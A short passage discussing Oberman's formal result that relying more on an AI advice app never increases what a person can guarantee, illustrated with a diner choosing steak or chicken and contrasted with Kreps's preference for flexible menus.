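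The approach works well for Oberman's main result because reliance on advice threatens every goal. Suppose a diner follows an app's advice 30% of the time and otherwise orders what she wants. Oberman measures what she can guarantee even if the advice is as bad as possible. The app may always recommend the dish she doesn't want, so she can guarantee the one she wants with probability 0.7, whether it is steak or chicken. If she follows the advice half the time, that probability falls to 0.5 for both dishes, so she has lost power however likely we think each goal is. Oberman proves that greater reliance never increases what a person can guarantee under any utility function, provided the AI can recommend anything she could have done herself.

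To measure the loss as a single number, Oberman uses the person's initial utility function, which is equivalent to putting all the probability on one taste. Spoiled fish or a second steak then adds no value to the menu. But if the diner wanted steak when she first used the app, losing the chance to order chicken also counts as no loss, even if she later wants it. Kreps's diner valued the longer menu because what she wanted could change, and Oberman leaves such changes to future work.
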